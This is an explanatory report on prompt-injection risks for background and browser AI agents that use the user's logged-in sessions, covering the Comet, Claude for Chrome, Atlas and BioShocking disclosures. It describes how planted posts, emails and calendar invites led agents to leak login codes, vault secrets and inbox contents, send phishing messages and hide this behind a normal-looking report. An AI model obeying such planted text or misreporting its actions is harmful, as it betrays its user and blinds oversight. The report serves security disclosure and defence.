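# Security and privacy risks of background AI agents that read logged-in web content

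## What a background agent does with a logged-in account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as opening a page or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. A background agent works on a schedule or continuously, without its user watching each step. Current examples include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, and OpenClaw, an open-source project that Peter Steinberger started in late 2025. Many background agents are also browser agents, which read and operate web pages in the user's own browser or in one that runs in the cloud.

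A background agent usually needs access to the user's accounts to be very useful, because a feed or an inbox shows little to a visitor who has not logged in. Other people write most of what appears there, and anyone who can post to the page can put text in front of the agent. Most of the security and privacy risks of background agents arise because the agent reads strangers' text while it has access to the user's accounts.

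### One cycle of work

Suppose a user asks an agent to watch a social feed and report anything important. A timer, called the heartbeat in OpenClaw's documentation, starts each check. By default it runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. Each time, the software sends the model a standing prompt in place of a user's message, with instructions to read and follow a short checklist. The sample checklist begins with a scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. Unless the user sets active hours, the timer runs day and night, which means 48 checks a day at the 30-minute setting.

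The agent then opens the page in a logged-in session, the period in which a website treats a browser as a particular user, usually because the browser holds a session cookie. It gets the user's own feed, including posts that friends share only with friends. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Claude for Chrome. All seven read the user's personalised version of pages, although Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user switched it to a logged-in state.

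Next, the page's text enters the model's input. Some agents receive the text directly, some read the page's underlying code, and some work from screenshots, as OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes for that product. The agent may take in more of the page than a person would. All seven agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read text below the visible part of the page, and Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that the page's code keeps off the screen. This content goes into the same input as the user's instructions, the earlier conversation and the agent's saved notes. The agent often sends that input to the servers of the company that runs the model. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats those servers as a separate trust zone, since data that reaches them has left the user's control.

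The model now chooses a step, such as opening a thread, following a link, drafting a reply or stopping, and the software carries it out. If the software submits a reply, the browser attaches the session cookie to the request and the website publishes the reply under the user's name. The result of each step goes back into the model's input and the model chooses again, so the agent can take many actions each time the timer starts it.

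Finally, the agent has a memory, made up of notes it stores and uses in later tasks. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of memory in OpenClaw and related agents. The short-term layer is the current session's context, which the software condenses into a summary when it grows too long. The long-term layer is a set of files that persist between sessions. The agent writes to those files when the user asks or on its own initiative, and in some configurations a model reviews the session before each condensing and decides what to save permanently.

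### Passwords, session cookies and connector tokens

A website uses a password to check who is logging in. Anyone who has the password can start new sessions from any computer and, on many sites, change the password or recovery address to lock the owner out. A second factor, such as a code on the owner's phone, blocks much of this. If the owner has used the same password on other sites, those accounts are also at risk.

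A session cookie is a string that a website gives the browser after a successful login. The browser sends it back with every later request, and the site accepts it as evidence that the user has logged in. Anyone who copies the cookie can therefore often skip the password and the second factor and do what the user can do in that session, such as read private messages, post, and perhaps buy things. Many sites ask for the password again before changing it or deleting the account, so a stolen cookie usually gives an attacker less control than a stolen password. The cookie stops working when it expires or the site ends the session.

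A connector lets an agent use a service such as email through the service's own programming interface instead of a browser. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service then issues a token to the agent's software. Anyone who holds the token can use the interface within those permissions without logging in. A token that permits only reading mail cannot be used to send it, and the user can revoke the token without changing their password. Even read-only access may let a stranger take over the user's accounts elsewhere, because websites send password-reset links and login codes by email.

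An attacker who plants text for an agent does not need to obtain any of these. The agent's software attaches the cookie or token automatically, so the attacker only has to influence what the agent does next. Keeping the password away from the model therefore matters less than one might expect. In August 2026 OpenAI added a sign-in form to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the user's credentials go straight to the browser, the model never sees them and OpenAI does not store them, but the browser keeps the cookies so that later tasks can return to the same login. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* identifies that retained session, on a computer at OpenAI, as the part users should think about. This seems right for prompt injection, because a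 hijacked model can still use everything the session opens, even though it cannot repeat a password it has never seen.

Which accounts an agent can reach depends on the browser it works in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the cloud browser has its own cookies and logins and does not touch the saved passwords, open tabs or existing sign-ins on the user's device, and that clearing a site's data there signs the user out. An agent in that browser can reach only the accounts the user has signed in to for it. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the Codex extension for Chrome is for tasks that need the user's existing profile, cookies and tabs. For most people, that covers nearly everything they use online. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode could even read passwords that the screen showed only as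 dots.

### Instructions in the page

In a prompt injection, text in the content an AI reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after Riley Goodside publicly shared a series of examples. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the text arrives through a page, a post or an email, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

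In an indirect injection, the user is the victim and has done nothing wrong. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own rules. Against a background agent, it is also typically a zero-click attack, which needs no action from the user because the agent opens the post as part of its normal work.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models allow no such separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of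 words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from a quotation. Developers can label the parts of the input and train the model to give some labels more weight, but the training does not guarantee that the model always will. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds and can disregard the label. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can get to act for them.

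He concludes that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability and should plan to limit the damage. However, one public test suggests that attacks may rarely succeed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an OpenClaw agent and try to extract a secret from it. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had standing orders not to reveal credentials. Willison (2026) reported in June that some 6,000 attempts had all failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training against injection is working, but added that it doesn't guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attacker. Training can make successful attacks rare without ruling them out, and the risk then depends on how many attempts the agent faces and what it can reach when one succeeds.

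Web agents can do more than the chatbots of 2022. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a prompt injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but can also make a web agent navigate, use tools and expose what is in its context.

### Why the same-origin policy does not help

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website's code from reading another website's data. It dates to 1995, according to the University of Washington's account of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's work. If a user has a bank and a malicious page open in neighbouring tabs, the malicious page's code cannot read the account balance or the bank's cookies.

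The same-origin policy restricts the code that websites run, but a person can still read a balance in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent can do the same. If it reads an email on one site and uses it to fill in a form on another, private data moves between the sites without either site's code breaking the policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can do this, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. Protection then becomes a matter of probability rather than a guarantee enforced by the browser. The policy doesn't apply to connectors at all, because the agent's software calls each service directly without going through a browser.

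Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, from a company that makes a rival browser, goes further and calls such protections "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a page's instructions. The Washington tests support something narrower, because the products differed a great deal:

- Firefox's AI Mode passed the agent nothing but the main text of a page that the user had chosen to summarise, and the agent could not act on the page.
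- Microsoft's Copilot in Edge read across tabs from different sites without asking, yet could not click or type.
- Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read material that one site had embedded from another, and could also enter text.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner moved data from one site to another through Atlas. They found the preconditions in the other three in that last group but no injection that worked, though they did not try to build sophisticated ones. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to their disclosure. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked an end-to-end injection, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. The two researchers advise users to avoid agentic browsers for now, which is unusually blunt advice for an academic security paper.

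### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick way to tell whether an agent is vulnerable to data theft. The trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker's text can get it to fetch private data and send it to someone who should not have it, which is called exfiltration.

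An agent that only reads a feed still takes in untrusted content. If it reads through the user's login, it also has access to private data: the feed includes restricted posts, the same session commonly opens direct messages and settings, and the agent's memory may hold anything the user has told it. Whether that data can leak depends on how strictly the agent is limited to reading. If it gets the feed through a connector with read-only permission and has no other tool that contacts the outside world, a successful prompt injection has no obvious way to send the data to an attacker.

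An agent assigned only to read often has tools that can do more. For example, an agent told to read a feed in a full browser can also use the reply box. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way to send data out, even if it only loads an image, because the request itself can carry information to whoever runs the receiving server. By that standard, many agents that seem only to read have all three capabilities.

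Even if an agent is strictly read-only, a planted post can change the summary it gives the user. Greshake and colleagues warned of this in 2023, describing language models as an easily manipulated layer between people and information, one that people tend to trust too much.

An agent that can also send messages has an explicit channel for leaking data, and a message from the user's account to a stranger's looks like ordinary use to the platform. Messages to friends arrive under the user's name, so friends tend to trust them. Some of those friends may run their own agents, for which the message is also untrusted content. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw this, describing email assistants that pass an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

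The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can delete posts, follow accounts or place orders can do damage even if it leaks no private data. For this reason, Roesner and Kohlbrenner treat forged actions on another site as a separate attack from data theft.

Willison recommends removing one of the three capabilities, and he thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. Injected text can still distort an answer, but it is less likely to get data to an attacker. Willison approved of the design, and inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, because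 it removes some functionality.

David C relays a stricter rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, a feed agent would lose access to direct messages and the reply box as soon as it read a stranger's post. The rule is hard to fault on security grounds, but it would also prevent much of what people want these agents to do.

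### What changes when nobody watches

Everything so far could happen to a person who watches a browser agent summarise one page, but that person might notice the agent open an unrelated site and could stop it. A background agent often gives the user nothing to notice. When an OpenClaw heartbeat finds nothing that needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word and the software drops the reply. The chat history also hides the prompt that started the round, although the underlying transcript may keep it.

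However, watching an agent does not reliably prevent harm. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers who were using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the test replaced the command in one approval prompt, the request for permission before an agent takes an action, with a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, according to figures that Willison relayed in August 2026. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and approving code differs from watching a feed, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research that also found that people overlook warnings and tire of frequent prompts. The main drawback of running an agent unattended is therefore probably not that nobody is there to click "deny", but that the problem is harder to trace afterwards. A user who was present may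 remember that the agent behaved strangely and know which page it was reading, while one who was asleep has to search thousands of posts for the one that caused it.

A background agent can read many more posts than a person would ask it to summarise, which raises the chance that an injection succeeds. If each post independently has a chance $q$ of containing an injection that succeeds, the chance of at least one success in $n$ posts is $1-(1-q)^n$. Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is one in 100,000. Someone who has an agent summarise ten pages a day reaches 300 in a month, with a risk of about 0.3%. An agent that reads fifty new posts in each of its 48 daily rounds reaches 72,000 in a month, with a risk of about 51%. Real posts are not independent, since an attacker may copy one text many times and an injection that fails once against a model will probably fail against it again. A repeat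 can still succeed, though, because a model does not respond identically on every reading.

An attacker who plants text on a social platform doesn't need to know who the victim is, whereas an email has to be sent to someone in particular. Zhang and colleagues compared the sources that a background agent might monitor. They rated social platforms as the ones where planting text takes little effort, the text can be left for readers to come across, and it blends in most easily with other content. These ratings are the researchers' worst-case judgements, not measurements.

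Memory can make the effect last longer. Greshake and colleagues had already noted that an injection could persist if it was copied into an assistant's memory. Zhang and colleagues tested a milder case, using false claims instead of instructions. They ran OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and had them read misleading posts during background rounds on a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The posts recommended software versions with known security holes, risky financial products and academic papers that do not exist. Later the researchers asked the agents to save their notes, opened a new session and gave them a related task.

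Whether the agents saved the false material depended on what the user asked them to save. With no request, they saved none of it. A casual hint to jot down anything interesting led them to save it in 26.7% of cases, and an explicit instruction to review the whole session and record useful findings raised that to 91.1%. After the explicit instruction, the agents gave answers misled by the false material in the new session 75.6% of the time, or 42.2% when they could search the web. In this set-up, background reading alone left no permanent trace. The false material persisted only when the user asked the agents to save something from the session, and the user had no way of knowing what the session included.

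The mixing happens because a heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation by default. OpenClaw has an optional setting that gives each heartbeat a fresh session, but the documentation recommends it mainly to save money on tokens. The experiments used the version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February would remove uneventful rounds from the transcript, but the researchers think the underlying problem would remain because the session would still be shared.

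A note in memory also tends to lose its source. Text that the agent would have attributed to a stranger's post on Monday might be stated as fact on Friday. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw a harmless form of this when Comet answered a question about a fictional Alice by combining facts from pages the user had visited earlier. They describe how an agent could recognise a fake bank page as fraudulent while viewing it, then weeks later give the user the page's phone number from memory. Signing the agent out of a website ends its access to that site but doesn't delete the notes it took there.

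## The Reddit comment that Perplexity Comet obeyed

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its assistant sits in a side panel and can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate other websites much as a person would. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration in which a Reddit comment caused the assistant to give away a user's login code. Brave engineer Artem Chaikin had examined Comet while the company was building its own similar agent, Leo.

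### One request for a summary

The researchers put their text in a comment on a Reddit post, behind a spoiler tag, which hides it until a reader clicks. In the demonstration, the user only opened the post and clicked the button that asks Comet to summarise the page.

While it was supposed to be summarising, the assistant used the person's Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit accounts. It posted their email address and a one-time login code from their inbox in a public reply on Reddit. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account without a password, because Perplexity lets people log in with a code sent by email. The attacker also didn't need a server to receive the data, because they could read it on Reddit.

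Brave traced the flaw to the model's input, where Comet included part of the page without separating it from the user's request. The same-origin policy did not stop the assistant from reading the inbox.

Chaikin and his co-author Shivan Kaul Sahib proposed that browsers mark page content as untrusted, check each action the model proposes against the user's request, and require the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email. However, a model may ignore the untrusted label, as David C described. Brave allowed for this and advised treating the model's output as potentially unsafe even when the input is properly labelled.

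Brave's remaining proposal was to separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing and give it as few permissions as possible. Brave asked why a browser should be able to open someone's email when they only want a summary of a Reddit discussion. This seems the most useful of the four ideas because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. If Comet had been unable to open other sites or post replies while summarising, the planted comment could have spoiled the summary but done little else.

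### Whether the fixes held

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later. On 28 July Brave retested and found the fix incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published a post about it on 20 August. Brave later added a note to the post saying that more testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. PPC Land published a statement from Perplexity's head of communications that the flaw is fixed.

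These accounts may be more compatible than they look, because a company can block the attack described in a report and truthfully call it fixed while a variation still works.

In a second report, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that barely visible text on a page could steer Comet when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. They reported the flaw on 1 October and published on 21 October, and their timeline records no fix. They also found a related weakness in Fellou, another AI browser, where the user only had to ask the assistant to visit the attacker's page. They concluded that the problem was systemic, and that agentic browsing would stay "inherently dangerous" until the whole category of browsers became safer.

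That conclusion is convenient for Brave, a rival that had not yet released its own agent. But Willison, who doesn't sell a browser, wrote after the first disclosure that Brave had "unsurprisingly found security holes you can drive a truck through". The disclosures may also have helped make browsers other than Comet safer. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

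### The audit before launch

Trail of Bits, a firm that Perplexity hired, provides better evidence that Brave was not exaggerating. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes work from April 2025, before Comet's launch and three months before Brave's first report.

The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which held the cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history connected the two. The auditors then looked for ways to misuse those tools through a web page.

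They found four techniques and built five working attacks from them. In each attack, the user asked Comet to summarise a page that the attacker controlled and had planted text on. Comet could access the user's logged-in Gmail, and each attack sent emails from that inbox to the attacker's server. Brave's case showed that an attacker doesn't need to own the page, because a comment on someone else's site is enough.

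Trail of Bits drew five recommendations from the audit, addressed to any company that builds AI into a product:

- Map what the system trusts and where data flows before launch, including risks that older methods of analysis miss.
- Treat the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.
- Attack the system regularly with a growing library of test injections, and don't assume that the model's training or a content filter will stop a determined attacker.
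- Give the agent only the permissions its main job requires, then audit what it can actually reach.
- Validate and monitor what goes into the model, as one would with any other untrusted input.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said in the same post that the work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not list the changes but refers readers to Perplexity's publications. Perplexity had therefore seen the general danger before it released the browser. Even if it closed every gap the auditors had found, its early defences did not remove that danger, since Brave got into Gmail through a summary request in July.

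### Perplexity's injection detector

Perplexity published a fuller defence in November 2025, in a paper that Polley co-wrote with researchers at Purdue University. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes a layered system that treats whatever the agent's tools return as untrusted, cleans up the raw page, runs a separate model over it to look for injections, and intervenes when that model finds one. One of the paper's examples of the threat is an instruction buried in a long forum comment thread, which is close to what Brave had demonstrated.

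The researchers built 14,719 sample web pages to train and test the detector, some with injections and some without. They added harmless text that resembles an attack to both kinds, so that a detector could not succeed by looking for suspicious phrases. They modelled the pages on 100,000 anonymised and redacted pieces of content from a production browser agent with millions of users. This made the test more realistic than earlier ones, which mostly used single lines of text. Material that an agent read for its users was therefore used in research, although in altered form.

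Perplexity's detector got an F1 score of 90.4%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 86.3%, and two small open-source detectors got about 35%. Perplexity's detector had an advantage because it had trained on pages made the same way as the test pages.

An F1 score is not the share of attacks that a detector catches. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection, with recall $R$, the share of injections that the detector flags:

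$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Given its score, the detector missed at most about 17.5% of the injections in this test. It would have missed that many (a recall of about 82.5%) if it never raised a false alarm. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed 9.6%.

That is still a large improvement for an agent that reads many posts. For the earlier example of an agent reading 72,000 posts a month, a detector that stopped nine in ten of the injections that would otherwise succeed would cut the monthly risk from about 51% to about 7%. This assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, though they have good reason to. A successor benchmark, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), records when a production system detected each injection, because attacks change over time.

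### A calendar invitation and local files

When Perplexity published that paper, it had two unresolved reports from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. Zenity (2026) announced the findings on 3 March 2026 as part of PleaseFix, its name for a family of weaknesses in several agentic browsers. In both Comet cases, the researchers planted their text in the description of a calendar invitation, below ordinary meeting details. People outside a user's circle can often send such invitations, even though a calendar feels more private than Reddit.

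Zenity describes the attacks as zero-click, though the user had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting. A background agent with standing instructions to manage a calendar would not need that request.

Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* summarises the first case, in which Comet could reach files on the user's computer. It opened sensitive files and sent their contents to the attacker in under a minute. Comet produced internal safety warnings, but it had already sent the data by the time it recognised the problem. Detection can prevent such a leak only if the software waits for the result before acting.

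Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from opening local files on its own, and on 13 February 2026 Zenity confirmed that the attack in its report no longer worked. A block in ordinary software is a stronger fix than better detection because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But it still has to cover every route to the files, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers got past it twice and told Perplexity both times.

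### The signed-in password manager

The second case concerned 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. The partnership brought 1Password's browser extension into Comet so that users could log in to sites more smoothly while the assistant worked. A companion post, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, describes what this made possible.

1Password protects accounts with an account password and a Secret Key, which the user's device generates and 1Password cannot recover. Signing in on a new device requires both, so an attacker who steals only the password cannot sign in from their own device.

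Comet began with neither secret, but it was working in a browser where the user had already unlocked the 1Password extension. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours. By default, an unlocked extension automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website, so Comet could open the user's vault of stored logins and notes just as the user could.

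In one of Zenity's two demonstrations, Comet exposed the username and password of an item in the user's 1Password vault. In the other, it changed the 1Password account's password and exposed the account's email address and Secret Key, which gave the attacker everything needed to take over the whole vault. Both times, Comet reported to the user that it had completed the calendar task normally.

Hiding the password from the model would not have prevented the second outcome, because the extension could supply the old account password wherever the website asked for it, without Comet learning it. Brave's demonstration worked similarly, using the open Gmail session in place of a password. In each case, the attacker used a session that the user had opened legitimately to obtain a credential that worked elsewhere. Closing the browser afterwards would not have taken that credential away from the attacker.

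According to Zenity, a second factor on the 1Password account would have stopped the attacker from signing in with the new password. Comet could still have read items in a vault that was already open.

### Who has to change the settings

1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, called it an "ecosystem-level risk" and pointed out that nobody had broken the encryption or bypassed a security control. They also noted that the extension fills in a login only on the sites saved with that login, that it has no command to export everything at once, and that an agent cannot use it while it is locked.

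All of this appears to be correct, but it is only partly reassuring. An attacker who takes over the account does not need an export command. 1Password had also agreed to put its extension into this particular browser, so its involvement was not simply the result of another company's decisions.

Zenity sent the report to the company and Perplexity on 3 November 2025. By 30 January 2026, the company had responded with settings that let users turn off the automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it filled in a login. Zenity found that the two settings together would have prevented the attack, but neither was on by default.

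Perplexity followed with three changes on 13 February. It improved its detection of this type of injection, made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, and let users and companies list sites where the agent may not operate. Zenity rated the list of blocked sites as the strongest change because it would have stopped the entire attack regardless of the planted text. It expected attackers to find ways around the improved detection, and users to start approving confirmation prompts without reading them. Zenity's reasoning is sound even though it sells controls of the kind it favours, but the list only covers sites that someone has thought to add.

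CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reported that Perplexity had issued a fix in February 2026. The fix included a block on local file access that applied to all users. But much of the protection for the password manager depended on users finding and changing the right settings in two products, which people who had never heard of the problem probably wouldn't have done.

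None of these disclosures describes a real victim. Brave, Trail of Bits and Zenity showed that the attacks could work but did not publish success rates, so a Comet user cannot infer from their demonstrations how likely an attack is during everyday use.

1Password has since designed a more careful arrangement for Anthropic's agent, Claude. The user approves a login, and 1Password's extension fills it in without Claude seeing the password or the one-time code. 1Password says the extension also removes its own buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent controls, so the agent can't use them to reach anything the user hasn't approved. As with ChatGPT's cloud browser, though, a hijacked agent could still use the session that the login opens.

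## Posts and emails that hijacked Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Claude work in the tabs and accounts its user already has open. ChatGPT Atlas was a complete browser from OpenAI with an agent built in. Zenity presented attacks on both at the Black Hat security conference in early August 2026. The attacks began when a user gave the agent an ordinary task, and they belong to the same PleaseFix family as the Comet attacks. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, Zenity also demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, and told all five vendors before it published.

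### One email and five services

In the Claude case, the researchers planted their text in an email to the victim's Gmail inbox. To a human reader it looked like a friendly invitation to coffee. The victim only had to ask Claude to summarise their latest emails. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* reports what happened to the victim's accounts:

- **Gmail:** the contents of the inbox went to the attacker's server.
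- **Google Drive:** the attacker's account gained permission to edit every file.
- **Slack, X and Claude.ai:** the attacker took over the accounts with the help of login codes and links that arrived in the inbox.

Claude then produced the summary, so the victim had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

The Drive result may be the hardest to undo. The sharing permission belongs to the file, so the attacker keeps access after the owner changes their password and signs out everywhere. The owner has to notice the unfamiliar account and remove it. The takeover of Claude.ai also exposes past conversations, uploaded files and any connectors the user has set up.

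Claude for Chrome had two modes at the time, "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". Zenity reports that the hijacking worked in both, because the approval prompts did not cover everything the agent could do. In the Drive case, the user approved a plan that looked like reasonable help with email and files but did not describe what the agent would actually do.

An employer's security software might not have caught the email either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says a company's web filter would rate it as benign because it is benign for a human reader. Zenity says an attacker could plant similar text in a Reddit post, a YouTube comment, an advertisement or a shared document.

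### A comment under an X post

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two successful attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, which Zenity considered the most hardened agentic browser it had tested. The attacks worked even though Atlas could not reach the files on the user's computer, blocked some pages, and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions.

Both attacks started with a comment planted under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to do something routine from the thread, such as signing them up for a newsletter, and the comment sent the agent to a page the researchers controlled. In the first attack, Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact from the user's account. In the second, it went to Amazon, filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A limit in Atlas's code stopped it from pressing the final purchase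 button. The researchers never broke that limit, but the order still went through by a route that did not involve the button.

Zenity distinguishes hard boundaries, which ordinary software enforces, from soft ones, which rely on a model to judge whether something looks suspicious. Every soft boundary failed in Zenity's tests. Atlas kept marking WhatsApp as a sensitive site while it sent the messages. The purchase limit worked as designed, but it covered only one button, so it didn't protect the user's money. Amazon is probably better placed to do that, because it sees every order, however it is placed. It could ask the customer to confirm any delivery to a new address through a channel the agent cannot use.

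The Atlas attacks needed a more specific request from the user than the Claude attack did. Far fewer people ask an agent to act on something in an X thread than ask for a summary of their inbox. But an attacker can leave a comment under a popular post with almost no effort, and it can stay there until someone makes such a request. Zenity gives no success rates for either product, and its recap of the conference presents the research alongside a $125 million funding round and an invitation to book a product demonstration.

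### What has changed since August

Zenity sent Anthropic its first report on 27 December 2025 and a second, covering the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, which receives such reports for Anthropic, closed the second as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first report was marked "Informative", a label for reports that do not lead directly to a fix, and Anthropic told Zenity that the second was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the flaws persisted. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the flaws in both products as unpatched.

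It is unclear whether Anthropic has since fixed these flaws, but the product has changed. *Claude in Chrome* now lets users either approve actions or have Claude work through a task with a safety check before each action. Claude also has a built-in browser, which could keep an agent away from the accounts open in Chrome. However, people who already use the extension stay in Chrome, with their existing logins, unless they change a setting. The safety check may stop many attacks, but if it relies on a model's judgement, it is another soft boundary.

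OpenAI received Zenity's report on 11 January 2026. On 17 February it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and called resistance to such attacks an active area of work. Zenity doesn't blame OpenAI for the lack of a patch, because the agent is designed to read content and act on it, and no single line of code causes the vulnerability.

OpenAI then shut Atlas down. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set its last day as 9 August, within a week of Zenity's presentation. OpenAI had planned to announce the closure a month earlier and presented it as a merger of products, so the timing is weak evidence that security was the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that the agent's work moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and to the cloud browser on OpenAI's servers.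 OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* reports that the desktop app's Computer Use feature can run one-off or recurring tasks in the background.

Zenity's tests of Atlas do not show that the same attacks work on these successors. But the successors combine the same elements, and users are less likely to be watching recurring tasks. The cloud browser's separate logins could at least keep a hijacked agent out of accounts such as WhatsApp.

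### BioShocking and the false situation

In mid-2026 the browser security company LayerX disclosed an attack it called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is led to believe in a false reality. LayerX planted the attack text on a web page and asked each agent to complete a task there. The agents used the user's logged-in session on the code-hosting site GitHub to reach a private work repository, copied login details from it and passed them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless text file in place of real secrets, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

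LayerX tested six products, and the attack worked on all of them. The vendors' responses varied:

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
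| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

Developers train models to refuse harmful actions, but a model must first recognise that an action is harmful, and a false account of the situation can prevent that. A locksmith who would never help a burglar may still open a door for someone who convincingly claims to live there. Telling the locksmith to disapprove more strongly of burglary would not help much, and telling an agent to be more careful probably wouldn't either.

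LayerX recommends that vendors require the user's confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account and let users restrict what the agent can reach, with strict defaults. Ordinary software can enforce both measures. LayerX also wants agents to raise an alarm when their situation no longer matches reality. That seems less dependable because it depends on the deceived model detecting the deception.

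The result shows that very different products shared the weakness. LayerX describes a proof of concept for each product but doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the attack's success rate is unclear. Like Perplexity's fixes for Comet, OpenAI's may not cover variations of the attack.

### A second extension giving the orders

Manifold Security, a firm that studies AI agents, found that another browser extension could start Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks without any planted text. The other extension needed permission to run code on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude. Claude for Chrome treated the other extension's request as if the user had made it.

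In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported nine such tasks. Three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc (including its comments) and calendar. Another three operated DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and the rest were practice exercises for new users.

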